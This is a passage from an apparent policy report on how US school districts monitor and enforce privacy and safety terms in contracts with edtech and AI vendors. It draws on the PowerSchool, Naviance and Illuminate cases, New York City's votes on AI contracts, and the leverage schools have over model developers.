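The Dutch cooperatives paid investigators to check whether Google had kept its promises. An American district can do this on a smaller scale for each important product it buys, but few seem to. Three well-known cases of alleged failures to protect pupils' data involved the companies PowerSchool and Illuminate Education and the college-planning product Naviance. No district found the problem in any of these cases by checking on its vendor.

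### What to do after signing

A district should start with an inventory of the products it uses, because it can't monitor a product it has forgotten. For each product, the inventory should list the person responsible, the data the vendor holds, the underlying AI model, the contract's end date and each report's due date. It should also include free accounts that teachers opened on their own.

The district can use the contract's due dates as a monitoring schedule. If a security report is due on August 1, somebody should check for it on August 2 and write to the vendor if it hasn't come. Sharp (2026), in *What PowerSchool Publicly Committed To That Your District's Contract Doesn't Require*, recommends reviewing the contract every quarter. Sharp also suggests having the district's lawyer list the PowerSchool clauses that the district has enforced in the past 12 months. If there are none, the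 district should find out whether PowerSchool complied with every clause or nobody checked.

AI products need more frequent checks. Each time the model changes, the district or its consortium should repeat the short test of 100 new messages. It should also read a sample of real conversations.

Reading a random sample of real conversations catches common faults but usually misses rare ones. Suppose a tutor gives away the answer in 2% of its conversations. A reviewer who reads 150 randomly chosen conversations has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and the reading takes five hours at two minutes each. But in the earlier example, only ten of the district's 50,000 weekly conversations involved a real risk of self-harm, so a sample of 150 would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. To find missed alerts, the district has to send test messages from a fictional pupil's account.

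The district also needs an incident log. Bad advice from an AI tutor can be harder to detect than data theft, because thieves often demand money, while the pupil may be the only person who knows about the advice. Teachers, pupils and parents should have one address for complaints. For each complaint, staff should record the date, the model version, a copy of the exchange and what the district did about it.

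If the log reveals a breach of contract, the district can escalate in steps it has planned in advance:

| Step | A security report is late | A tutor misses a self-harm alert |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Write to the vendor the next day, quoting the clause | Switch off pupils' access first, then write |
| Cure | Give the vendor 30 days to send the report | Keep the feature off while the vendor repairs it |
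| Penalty | Pay no fees for the days the report is late | Pay no fees until the product passes a new test |
| Termination | Leave if the report hasn't come after 30 days | Leave if the product fails the new test |

The notice should be in writing and go to the address in the contract, because a complaint to a sales representative may not start the cure period.

Monitoring vendors is a lot of work for a small district. Mount Mansfield in Vermont uses more than 110 tools. If ten of them are high-risk and take 12 hours a year each, and the other 100 take half an hour each, the total is 170 hours a year. That is a little over four weeks of one person's time, or $12,750 at $75 an hour, not including live testing.

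### How rarely districts enforce

Figures on how often districts audit vendors or end contracts over a breach are scarce, so most of the evidence is indirect.

The theft of school records from PowerSchool in December 2024 gives a rough measure of how often districts act against a vendor. It affected 4,700 districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). Six months after the theft, Today's General Counsel's *Memphis School District Sues PowerSchool Over Data Breach* (2025) reported that more than 100 districts were pursuing legal action, or roughly 2% of those affected. This understates districts' interest in enforcement, because a class action can win money for districts that never hire a lawyer. But the breach was unusually easy to notice, so districts presumably act even less often over a late report or an undisclosed subprocessor.

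States rarely enforce their student privacy laws either. In November 2025, California, Connecticut and New York settled with Illuminate Education. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first enforcement action under California's and Connecticut's student privacy laws and the second major one under New York's Education Law 2-d.

### PowerSchool's breach of December 2024

PowerSchool stores academic, medical and other records for more than 18,000 customers in North America. The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026) sets out how hackers obtained data on about 50 million people. The judge had to accept the plaintiffs' account as true at that stage, so these are allegations:

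- **Early 2024:** PowerSchool announced plans to move security and IT work abroad and began cutting staff.
- **June 6:** The investment firm Bain Capital agreed to buy a majority of the company.
- **August and September:** Intruders entered PowerSchool's systems and copied data.
- **October 1:** The sale closed. Bain replaced the board and had PowerSchool send more security work to contractors, including a company called Movate.
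- **December 20:** A criminal group, ShinyHunters, used a Movate employee's stolen login to enter through a customer support portal.
- **December 28:** PowerSchool discovered the breach.
- **January 7, 2025:** PowerSchool notified its customers.

PowerSchool learned of the theft when the criminals demanded a ransom, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, lawyers for the affected individuals. The company paid, but the criminals kept the data and later tried to extort several districts.

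PowerSchool took ten days to tell schools about its data breach. A district with the National Data Privacy Agreement's 72-hour deadline would have had grounds to complain if PowerSchool confirmed the breach soon after discovering it. But no notice deadline could have helped during the four months when intruders allegedly had access and PowerSchool didn't know.

#### What PowerSchool had promised

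The districts' contracts had strong security terms, if their lawyers are right. KTMC, one of the districts' law firms, lists several of PowerSchool's promises in *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*. Contractors would need a second proof of identity besides a password and have to change their passwords regularly. PowerSchool would monitor its network for suspicious activity and encrypt identifiable data in motion or in use. The firm alleges that PowerSchool broke these promises and that the hackers took unencrypted data.

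These terms were much more specific than a promise of "adequate" security, but the districts seem to have lacked evidence that PowerSchool was following them. A district could have asked every year for a list of the contractor accounts that could reach its data, with proof that each one required a second step at login. PowerSchool might have refused or answered wrongly, but a refusal would have been a useful warning.

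A change of owner also deserves as much attention as a change of AI model. According to the complaint, PowerSchool's security staff, contractors and board all changed within a year, while schools went on using a product with the same name.

#### The districts' claims

Memphis-Shelby County Schools in Tennessee sued PowerSchool for breach of contract in 2025 over a data theft. The district had paid the company more than $21 million since 2013, according to *MSCS demanda a empresa de software californiana por filtración de datos* (Canti, 2025). It had confirmed that the theft exposed data on at least 485,267 current and former students and 23,903 staff.

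A federal court in California is handling the suits together. On March 18, 2026, it issued four orders on claims by individuals and districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026). KTMC reports that the court let the districts' contract claims against PowerSchool go forward. A week later, the court let one group of districts pursue claims against Movate. It dismissed the districts' claims against Bain for lack of jurisdiction, and the districts filed a new complaint to fix this.

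The districts have won the right to continue their case, almost 15 months after PowerSchool discovered the breach. The case has moved to discovery, in which the parties must give each other evidence. The court hasn't decided whether PowerSchool broke its contracts.

#### Texas and Canada

Texas sued PowerSchool separately in September 2025. *Texas sues PowerSchool over breach compromising info of over 880,000 students, teachers* (Dissent, 2025) quotes the attorney general's accusation that PowerSchool misled customers about its security. The suit uses state laws on deceptive trade practices and identity theft, so Texas doesn't need to be a party to any school's contract. But districts have a reason to keep contracts, questionnaires and signed attestations, because these could help a state prove what a company claimed.

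PowerSchool made its clearest commitments to Canada's federal privacy commissioner. In a letter dated July 15, 2025, it agreed that by the end of the year it would review who had access to its systems. It also agreed to renew its ISO 27001 security certificate and undergo an independent security assessment by March 31, 2026. The commissioner obtained these commitments in less than seven months, while the American cases were still at an early stage.

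Sharp compared the letter with PowerSchool's standard American contract and found that it doesn't entitle districts to the same evidence. American districts can still ask for that evidence or make it a condition of renewal. They should ask for the security assessment as well as the certificate. The letter describes the certificate as a "recertification", which suggests that PowerSchool had held one before.

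According to Sharp, Ontario's privacy commissioner found in November 2025 that 20 school boards and the province's education ministry had failed in their own duties to safeguard the data, and wrote that institutions "cannot outsource accountability". The finding doesn't bind American districts, but FERPA also requires a school to keep direct control over how a vendor uses student records. That control is hard to demonstrate if nobody has checked what the vendor does with them.

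### Naviance and the alleged tracking

Students use Naviance to research colleges and communicate with their schools. Chicago's public schools required their students to use it. PowerSchool acquired Naviance along with its earlier owner, Hobsons. In August 2023, a Chicago student known as Q.J. sued PowerSchool, Hobsons, the school board and Heap, whose software analyzes how people use websites.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that website operators can add Heap's code to their sites to record "every click, swipe, tap, pageview and fill". The plaintiff, Q.J., alleged that Naviance used this code to intercept confidential communications. According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026), the suit also alleged that tracking technology in Naviance sent names, ID numbers,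 photographs and survey responses to Google, Microsoft and Heap. The defendants deny wrongdoing.

Inspecting the data traffic would have cost an estimated $1,200 to $3,000 and would probably have revealed the trackers, because such code usually sends data straight from the user's browser. Proving the case in court took far more work. The defendants handed over more than 503,000 pages of documents, and Q.J.'s lawyer questioned three former PowerSchool employees under oath.

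#### What the judge decided about the contract

PowerSchool argued that its contract with Chicago allowed it to share data with "subcontractors" such as Heap. Q.J. replied that Heap had collected far more than the contract anticipated. In August 2025, the judge put off deciding the question. A contract that names each subprocessor and its purpose would leave much less room for this kind of dispute.

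The judge also let Q.J. try to enforce the district's contract. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, but a court may make an exception for someone the parties intended to benefit directly. Chicago's contract required PowerSchool to serve students and protect their data, so the judge found Q.J.'s argument plausible enough to let the claim continue.

Districts could add a sentence to the contract that names pupils as intended beneficiaries of the privacy terms. Families could then bring claims over a breach that the district had missed or preferred to ignore. Vendors would probably resist, since one mistake could expose them to claims from thousands of families.

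#### The settlement

In January 2026, after four mediation sessions, the parties agreed on a $17.25 million payment. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* scheduled the final hearing for August 19, just over three years after Q.J. sued. The terms take effect only if the court gives final approval.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) limits outside code in Naviance for two years, but the limit is closer to a compulsory legal review than a ban. PowerSchool may not use code from companies such as Heap, Google and Microsoft unless a new committee decides that the use is lawful. PowerSchool creates the committee itself, and the agreement doesn't require any outside members. The limit also exempts subprocessors that store data, such as Amazon Web Services.

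The deletion terms are stronger. Heap must delete its data on the affected students within 10 days of the final judgment, and its backup copies within 30. PowerSchool must tell Google, Microsoft and the analytics company Hotjar to delete theirs. It must also name the tracking technologies in Naviance's privacy statement and display a banner for nine months, but the banner's required text only advertises PowerSchool's commitment to privacy and doesn't mention the lawsuit.

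Chicago's schools would have to change their contracts with every vendor that handles student data. The new clauses would require vendors to obey federal and Illinois laws against intercepting communications, in addition to student privacy laws. At least once a year, after a "reasonable and diligent investigation", each vendor would have to declare under penalty of perjury that it reasonably believes it is complying with the whole contract. These duties would last four years unless the law changes substantially first.

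This declaration is better than an ordinary attestation because somebody at the company has to investigate before signing and risks prosecution for lying. It is still weaker than an audit, because a manager who asks the engineers a few questions and honestly believes their wrong answers hasn't committed perjury. The district could make the declaration more useful by asking for the investigation's findings and checking a few of them each year.

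Chicago's new terms would also apply to AI vendors that handle student data. A company whose chatbot used outside analytics software to record pupils' conversations would have to consider the eavesdropping laws before signing.

### Illuminate Education's breach

Illuminate's databases held pupils' grades, disciplinary records and special education information. An intruder obtained some of these databases between December 28, 2021, and January 8, 2022, when the company's security team noticed suspicious activity. Illuminate began notifying districts about three months later, in April 2022, according to THE Journal's *Aeries Settles Data Breach Lawsuit for $1.75M; Illuminate Suit is Dismissed* (2023).

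The three states alleged that the intruder used the login of an employee who had left years earlier. They also alleged that Illuminate had failed to encrypt stored data, kept its backups too close to its active databases and made claims about its security that didn't match its practices. Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

A questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed the old login, because almost any company will say it closes the accounts of people who leave. An auditor could have found the login by comparing the list of active accounts with the list of current employees.

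Some families sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in April 2023 because they hadn't plausibly alleged any actual identity theft. The stolen data included academic and behavior records, but Illuminate said it didn't include Social Security numbers or financial information. The dismissal is a bad precedent for victims of AI breaches, because a leaked conversation in which a pupil describes trouble at home could hurt her badly without containing any information useful for identity theft.

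The states reached their settlement on November 6, 2025, 46 months after Illuminate noticed the intrusion. Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million, encrypt data, monitor its network and commission an independent security assessment every year. It must also tell schools about material changes before they take effect, remind them annually about data retention and deletion, and revise its contracts with Connecticut districts to comply with state law. Districts would otherwise have had to negotiate several of these protections themselves.

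The Federal Trade Commission announced its own settlement with Illuminate in December 2025. K-12 Dive reports that the breach exposed data on more than 10 million students.

### What the penalties amount to per person

The payments are small once divided by the number of people involved.

| Settlement | Payment | People | Per person | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naviance | $17.25 million | Over 10 million eligible | About $1.70 | Students who file a claim, after fees and costs |
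| Illuminate and three states | $5.1 million | Over 10 million affected nationwide | About $0.50 | The three states |

The Illuminate figure is too low as a measure of what those states obtained, because many of the affected pupils lived elsewhere.

In the Naviance case, the students' lawyer may ask for up to 37% of the fund after other expenses. If there were no other expenses, a 37% fee would leave $10.9 million, or about $1.09 per eligible person. If only 5% filed claims, each claimant would get around $22, but the defendants wouldn't pay any more in total.

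How well fines deter a company depends on their total. Suppose a company with data on 10 million pupils could prevent a breach by spending $1 per pupil on security, or $10 million. That is almost twice what Illuminate paid the states. A company that cared only about fines might prefer to take the risk, especially since it may never get caught. Legal bills, lost customers and the cost of the required security program make carelessness less attractive, but those costs are also uncertain.

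The PowerSchool case could be more expensive because it involves more people and more sensitive data. At the Naviance rate, 50 million people would receive a total of about $86 million, or about 1.5% of the $5.6 billion Bain paid for PowerSchool.

### Why districts seldom enforce

The first obstacle is detecting problems. A teacher can see that a tutor is slow or gives wrong answers, but not that a contractor's account lacks a second login step or that a web page is sending clicks to Heap. Hackers, a student's lawyer and a company's security team could all see the problems better than the districts could.

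A district that discovers a breach may recover too little from the vendor to justify pursuing a claim. Memphis-Shelby's payments to PowerSchool averaged about $1.75 million a year. If a contract like that capped liability at one year's fees, the vendor would owe at most about $3.44 for each of the 509,170 people whose data the district confirmed was exposed. If notifying them and monitoring for fraud cost $10 per person, the total would be $5.1 million, and the district would have to pay over $3.3 million of it.

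Termination is often a weak threat too, because the vendor knows a district can't easily replace the system that holds its grades and attendance records in the middle of a school year. Ending the contract also doesn't recover stolen data.

The district may also be on the same side as the vendor in court. Chicago's school board was a defendant in the Naviance case and joined several of PowerSchool's arguments for dismissal. Government Technology's *PowerSchool, Chicago Schools Agree to Pay $17.25M Settlement* reports that the suit accused the board of having "failed to oversee vendors". A board in that position has little reason to announce that its vendor broke the contract, since parents could ask why it didn't notice sooner. The board shares responsibility for the settlement fund with the other defendants, so public money may pay for part of it.

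The risk of being sued could encourage districts to monitor vendors, because a record of checks and written complaints is a good defense. But this will happen only if courts and regulators treat a district that found and reported a breach less harshly than one that ignored it. Otherwise, officials will learn to avoid checking for breaches.

For these reasons, families have done much of the enforcement. Four students are suing Microsoft over data it allegedly collected through school-provided products such as Microsoft 365 and Minecraft Education. Microsoft argues that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*. Courts have let some other cases continue. A Florida judge allowed negligence and contract claims to proceed over a 2025 breach at the online education provider Kaplan, according to Law360's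 *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit*.

Doug Levin, who heads a nonprofit that helps schools with cybersecurity, told K-12 Dive that courts and regulators are starting to hold education companies accountable for broken privacy promises, but that fewer cases about school cybersecurity have succeeded. An AI vendor that misuses data therefore faces a growing legal risk. The risk is less clear for a vendor whose AI tutor gives pupils harmful advice, because all three cases here were about data rather than how a product behaved.

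### Where buyers did use their contracts

It is hard to find a completed case in which an American district used its contract to make a vendor repair a product or pay for a breach. Los Angeles stopped payment on one of AllHere's invoices, which saved some money but couldn't rescue the chatbot. The districts suing PowerSchool may achieve the first major success, though they will probably wait years for a result.

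The Dutch buyers of Google Workspace did better without going to court. They checked Google's written commitments and raised any faults in their regular meetings with the company.

American consortia could copy this at a modest cost. If one office spent 12 hours a year on each of 200 common products, the work would take 2,400 hours and cost $180,000, or $360 for each of 500 districts. The office could collect security reports, inspect data traffic, watch for changes in a product's owner or AI model, and warn every member when it found a problem. The Education Cooperative already does some of this work for its members.

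The office couldn't declare a breach on its own under an agreement like the National Data Privacy Agreement, because each district is a party to its own contract. But it could draft one notice for all its member districts to sign and send on the same day. A vendor that might ignore a letter from one district with 2,000 pupils would have trouble ignoring 500 such letters, especially if each district could stop paying 30 days later.

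## Refusing to buy, and leaving a vendor

A vendor can treat a late payment or a letter of complaint as an annoyance unless it might lose next year's renewal. But refusing to buy also hurts the buyer, and the vendor can often guess how much.

Suppose a district pays $6,000 a year for a reading program, and 40 teachers have built lessons around it. If each teacher needs ten hours to learn a replacement and rewrite lessons, at $75 an hour, leaving costs $30,000, or five years of fees. The vendor can then ignore most complaints worth less than $30,000 to the district. Turning down a new product is much cheaper, as it was for the Dutch universities that followed SURF's advice against Copilot.

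New York City has tried both kinds of refusal since 2024.

### The panel that votes on contracts

The Panel for Educational Policy is New York City's school board. The mayor appoints most of its members, and for years it approved nearly everything the mayor's officials proposed. GovTech's *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures* links the panel's growing independence to a 2022 change in state law, which gave members one-year terms. A mayor can now decline to reappoint members who vote against the mayor's proposals but can't remove them mid-term.

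The Panel for Educational Policy votes on quite small purchases. One of its agendas (2024) includes a software company that the city expected to pay $25,000 a year. But individual schools do much of the buying.

The power to refuse contracts can also invite pressure from losing bidders. In March 2025 the panel delayed a vote on network contracts worth $517 million after a losing bidder asked it to, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending* (2025). The panel's chair, Greg Faulkner, said, "We've just opened the door for others to do the same thing."

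### The votes on AI products

| Date | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI reading tutor from EPS Learning, $1.9 million | City withdrew it before the vote |
| October 29, 2025 | EPS Learning, Lumi and Kiddom | Not approved |
| December 17, 2025 | Four AI products, three of them from October | Not approved |
| April 29, 2026 | Kaplan, $500,000 | Approved |
| April 29, 2026 | Age of Learning | Rejected |

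The first proposal failed because the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, wanted the education department to evaluate AI tools and write a citywide policy before signing large contracts. The department called his statement "knee-jerk" and withdrew the contract two hours later. It pointed out that only selected pupils who struggled with reading used the tutor, and that schools had used it for years. EPS Learning had told the city that 46,000 pupils in 162 schools were already using it (Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024)).

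The accounts of the two votes in 2025 come from campaigners who wanted the contracts to fail. One account, *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* (Haimson, 2025), is by a campaigner who had asked the panel to insist on independent security audits, privacy impact assessments and peer-reviewed evidence of learning. Haimson co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and sat on the department's AI working group. She says an official refused to give the working group a list of the AI products in schools, citing non-disclosure agreements with the vendors.

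Three of the products were back on the agenda seven weeks later. In *Letter to PEP members on why they should vote down AI products*, Haimson (2025) argued that the city still had no rigorous protections. According to *Craig Garrett on the need for human-centered schools* (Garrett, 2026), all four contracts failed.

More than 100 people testified at the April meeting, which lasted nearly seven hours. Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* reports that several speakers brought up a recent breach at Kaplan that affected 1.4 million people. The panel still approved the contract with Kaplan, which had also added AI to its test-preparation products.

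It rejected Age of Learning, whose software teaches reading and math to children up to second grade. A representative promised that teachers could turn the software off at any time. In a description quoted in NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), the city said the contract contained no AI products, only an optional feature that could use AI to make recommendations from de-identified test results. Haimson doubted that a company could make personal recommendations without knowing who the pupils were. A company probably could, by attaching the recommendations to code numbers that only the school can match to names.

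The two April decisions are hard to explain as judgments about safety, since the company with the known breach won. The panel may reasonably have been stricter about software for four-year-olds. But a vendor studying these votes would have learned little about what to improve.

### The Oracle contract

In August 2026, the panel also refused a $1.65 million extension of a contract with the software company Oracle. Education officials said that no AI tools were attached to the contract and that losing it could disrupt "mission critical" systems. These included a help center for more than 150,000 employees and an enrollment center that takes about 1,000 calls a day. According to Chalkbeat, members' doubts about data privacy and AI spending outweighed the officials' arguments.

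The panel approved the extension on September 30, after officials had repeated their warnings. Zimmerman (2026), in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*, gives the votes:

| | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| September | 16 | 4 | 2 |

A contract needs 13 votes to pass. Participation rose from 17 members in August to 22 in September, while the "no" side lost only two votes, so the contract may have failed the first time partly because members were absent.

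The officials had the better argument. If the contract had no AI in it, rejecting it was a poor way to make AI safer, and the panel had no replacement for the help centers. Oracle also learned from the reversal that the city couldn't easily do without it. If a board wants vendors to believe its refusals, it should refuse only products that schools can manage without.

### The limits on pupils' AI

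The city's general AI policy also kept changing. The schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks soon after its release in late 2022, but later reversed that decision. In March 2026 they issued "traffic light" guidance that allowed pupils to use AI with caution. Parents protested, and 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for a pause in AI adoption (GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026)).

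In July the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, asked principals to stop buying software until the city had finished new guidance. He exempted software needed for legally required services or for opening schools. Many schools submit a new order every year even for programs they have long used, so the pause could also affect products already in use. One principal told Chalkbeat that the school had already set its budget and planned extra help for pupils around particular programs (*Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026).

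The new policy came on September 2, eight days before classes began. For the 2026–27 school year, it bans generative AI that pupils use directly through eighth grade. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) adds these rules:

- No pupil of any age may use a companion chatbot.
- Up to 50,000 high school pupils may try five approved AI tools, in at most five classes per school.
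- Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.
- Pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and those in career programs can get exceptions.

The city also said it would disable the AI features of about 38 programs already in its schools and drop any program whose AI it couldn't disable. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) lists Amira, the reading tutor sold through EPS Learning, among the affected products. The city had withdrawn a contract for Amira in 2024, and the panel had refused it twice in 2025, but schools were still allowed to use the program. Refusing a central contract therefore didn't remove the product from classrooms.

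Campaigners had wanted the policy to go further. Thousands of parents and teachers had signed a petition for a two-year moratorium, and the parent campaigner Kelly Clancy objected that high school pupils would be "guinea pigs" in the pilots. But Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called the policy a "knee-jerk reaction" and told Klein that children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway and that poor children would suffer.

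The city's separate ban on devices for its youngest pupils showed how a broad rule can block something useful. The ban threatened to end virtual tutoring for hundreds of struggling readers, and the city granted an exception in October, according to Zimmerman (2026) in *NYC's classroom device ban already has its first exception*.

### Whether vendors changed and came back

A handful of companies on the list of 38 said they had turned off their AI features and received permission to operate in city schools again, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). This is a quick result for a policy less than two months old, but there is little sign so far of a company returning to New York with a safer AI feature.

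Other companies said their products didn't use the kind of AI the city had banned, and they didn't know why they were on the list. Without an explanation, they couldn't know what to fix. The city hadn't published the list, and Chalkbeat got it only after more than a month of requests. One of the 38 products was a chatbot the education department had developed itself. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised the city would work with companies to meet its standards, and had said "those standards have to be public".

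Another New York agency got a more specific change by demanding one. Talkspace, which has a $27 million city contract to counsel teenagers online, was sharing their data with social media companies, according to a letter from the campaign group Class Size Matters on the same blog as Garrett's remarks. After months of pressure, the city's health department rewrote the contract to require Talkspace to remove social media trackers from its web pages. The group is describing its own success, but the demand was clear enough that anyone could check whether Talkspace had complied.

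### A refusal with questions attached

Two New Mexico districts attached conditions to their refusal in the summer of 2026. The state requires schools to use Amira to assess reading from kindergarten to second grade, though it hadn't originally chosen Amira. Schools had been using a program called Istation, and Amira's maker bought the company behind it.

Amira listens to pupils read aloud. Parents in Santa Fe worried that the company was recording children's voices to train commercial products. On July 30, the superintendent paused the program until the state gave direction on privacy. If none came by August 14, she said, the district would use i-Ready, which it already used for math and which doesn't record voices.

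Los Alamos also paused Amira and switched to a reading test that teachers give in person. Its superintendent wrote to the state that families were asking where the recordings were, how long the company kept them and who could hear them. By early August the state was working with Amira on these concerns and had promised guidance with options for schools (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*).

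These refusals were well designed because the company could answer the questions in writing and both districts had a substitute ready. But the two districts were small customers, and Albuquerque, the state's largest district, kept using Amira. It had a decent reason to do so, since its first and second graders had just recorded their highest reading scores since at least 2021, though the scores don't prove that Amira caused the improvement.

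New York and the two New Mexico districts objected to the same product within a few weeks of each other. If they had sent one list of questions with one deadline, the company would have had much more business at stake.

### A pause or a list of conditions

Suppose a safety improvement would cost a vendor $200,000, and New York is considering a $1.9 million contract. Ignoring the cost of providing the product, the improvement pays for itself if it raises the vendor's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

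A vendor has a reason to make a safety improvement only when the buyer's decision depends on it. If the city will buy the product regardless, or refuse it regardless, the improvement doesn't raise the chance of a sale. For a vendor whose customers each pay $6,000, it would take 34 districts making the same demand to justify the same work.

New York's ban through eighth grade is close to an unconditional refusal to buy this year. A company can't offer its tutor to a sixth grader even if it makes the tutor much better at handling a distressed child. The high school pilots come closer to a conditional offer, but the city has already chosen the five tools. It chose them partly because they let pupils do their own thinking, but it didn't publish a score that another company could try to beat. New York City Public Schools says its central review currently covers only data privacy and security,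 and that it intends to add checks on bias and on how well products teach.

A blanket pause has advantages, though. It protects children immediately, and a district can adopt one without knowing how to test a chatbot. It also makes sense if the objection is to young children using generative AI at all, since no vendor can fix that. Some harms, such as weaker thinking skills, may take years to measure. Los Angeles announced its pause, which covers all pupils using district-owned devices, on the same day as New York.

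A pause can give vendors an incentive to improve their products if the buyer uses the time to write conditions. New York expects recommendations from an advisory coalition in April 2027. If the city then publishes measurable requirements, such as a self-harm test with a pass mark, vendors would have about five months to meet them before the next school year. That is enough time to retest a product and change its instructions, but probably not to rebuild it. The city would therefore do better to publish a draft this winter.

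The conditions also have to last. New York has changed its policy on AI for pupils several times in four years, and a vendor that expects another reversal may prefer to wait for it.

### Planning the exit before it is needed

A district can make its threat to leave more believable by doing part of the work in advance. For a product used through the school year, the calendar might look like this:

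| When | What the district does |
|---|---|
| October | Exports a sample of its data and opens it in another program |
| January | Sends the vendor its conditions for renewal, with an April 1 deadline |
| April | Checks the vendor's answers, then renews or orders a replacement |
| June | Exports everything, checks the files and closes pupils' accounts |
| July | Asks the vendor to delete the data; trains teachers on the replacement |
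| September | Collects written proof of deletion |

The district should test **export** early because a vendor may offer "full export" and deliver thousands of PDF files that no other program can read. For an AI product, the district should also save the instructions teachers wrote for their own chatbots and any conversations it needs as evidence of a breach. Teachers can keep copies of their instructions in an ordinary document from the start, ready to try in another product.

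Deletion has to come last because the district can't recover a missing file once the vendor has deleted the data. The National Data Privacy Agreement gives the vendor 60 days to delete it, so the district collects proof in September.

The replacement doesn't have to use AI. Los Alamos replaced software with a test that teachers could administer themselves. A fallback like this may take more staff time, but it only has to be good enough to use for a few months while the vendor repairs its product or the district finds another.

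A district can't wait until June to deal with a serious danger, so before pupils start using a product, it should test whether it can switch off the AI and keep the rest of the program running.

Central offices also need to know when their contracts end. New York City's contract-management software has had no meaningful update in more than 20 years, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2026), which promised in September to replace it. A small district can add a reminder to its inventory for each contract, set for six months before the renewal date.

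#### Where the pupils go

A pupil who loses an AI tool at school may use a consumer chatbot at home. *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that New York blocks ChatGPT and Claude in every grade. But the school can't control what a child does on a family laptop. The district has no contract with the chatbot's company for that use, and no school employee gets an alert if the child writes about self-harm.

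How many pupils will switch to a consumer chatbot probably depends on what they lose. A seven-year-old whose reading tutor disappears is unlikely to open ChatGPT instead. A 13-year-old who used a school tutor for algebra homework might well, and the consumer version may simply give the answer.

A district that pauses AI can reduce this risk by offering homework help from a person and by teaching pupils about the chatbots they can use at home. New York's two required AI lessons are for high school pupils, so they won't reach the 13-year-old. The city could also survey pupils anonymously about their AI use at home, now and in the spring, to find out whether the pause is reducing that use or only moving it out of school.

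## How far school buyers can reach model developers

Most of the concessions schools have won from developers so far apply only to school accounts. But the consumer chatbot a pupil uses at home may run on the same model as the tutor her school switched off. If a district could change the model itself, it would protect her in both places.

### Contract, product and model

| What changes | Example | Who gets the benefit |
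|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | OpenAI agreed to repay California State University's costs after a data breach | The university |
| The education product | Google built a version of ChromeOS for Dutch schools | Schools that get that version |
| The underlying model | Google built LearnLM, its models tuned for teaching, into Gemini 2.5 in 2025 | Everyone who uses Gemini 2.5 |

New contract terms require little from a developer beyond its lawyers' time. A new product version requires work from engineers, as the Dutch buyers found. A change to the model also affects every other customer, so the developer has to consider whether those customers want the change.

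OpenAI's "study mode" shows the difference between the last two levels. At its launch in July 2025, it gave students hints and questions instead of finished answers. OpenAI produced this behavior by adding written instructions to its ordinary model, and said it planned to train the behavior into its main models later. Anthropic offered a similar mode to universities first, then to all users a few months later.

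These features show that education can influence the products developers offer to everyone. But developers designed the features on their own initiative, and no school seems to have made them a condition of purchase. Students can also switch study mode off.

Some school requirements are much easier than others to extend to all of a developer's customers. Hardly any customer wants a model that responds badly to a suicidal message, so a developer that fixes this for schools has good reason to fix it for everyone. But a requirement to give hints before answers wouldn't suit an accountant who asks for a formula. Flattery is a harder case because it can harm users who enjoy it. School buyers should therefore ask for model-wide changes to how models handle crises and dangerous advice, and accept a school-only version for how a tutor teaches.

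### What schools are worth to a developer

OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year. It doesn't publish how much of that comes from education. Grand View Research estimated the American market for AI in education at $2.5 billion in 2025. If OpenAI received a tenth of that, education would provide roughly 1% of its revenue.

California State University's contract with OpenAI provides an upper estimate of what OpenAI could earn from public schools. The university agreed to pay about $17 million over 18 months for roughly 520,000 students and staff, or around $22 per person per year. If each of the roughly 49 million public school pupils in the US had an account at that price, OpenAI would earn about $1.1 billion a year, between 4% and 5% of its revenue. It currently earns far less than that from schools, and it offers ChatGPT for Teachers for free.

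Google depends even less on this money. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the entire American market for AI in education would have been about 0.6% of its revenue.

Most districts also pay developers indirectly. If 500 districts each pay a tutoring company $6,000 a year, and the company spends a tenth of that on OpenAI's model, cancelling together would cost the company $3 million a year and OpenAI $300,000. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than 16 years of those fees to recover the cost of a $5 million safety improvement. The same boycott could ruin the tutoring company, so it puts much more pressure on the company to change its product than on OpenAI to change its model.

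#### Future users and reputation

Schools also introduce developers to future customers. In January 2026, NBC News reported that internal Google documents disclosed in a lawsuit linked children's early use of Google products to lifelong brand loyalty.

Students who go on to pay for a chatbot they used at school would bring its developer some revenue, but probably not much. About 3.8 million pupils finish high school in the United States each year. If using a chatbot at school led an extra 2% of them to pay $20 a month for it as adults, each year's graduates would add about $18 million in annual revenue. Ten years of graduates would add about $182 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's current annual revenue.

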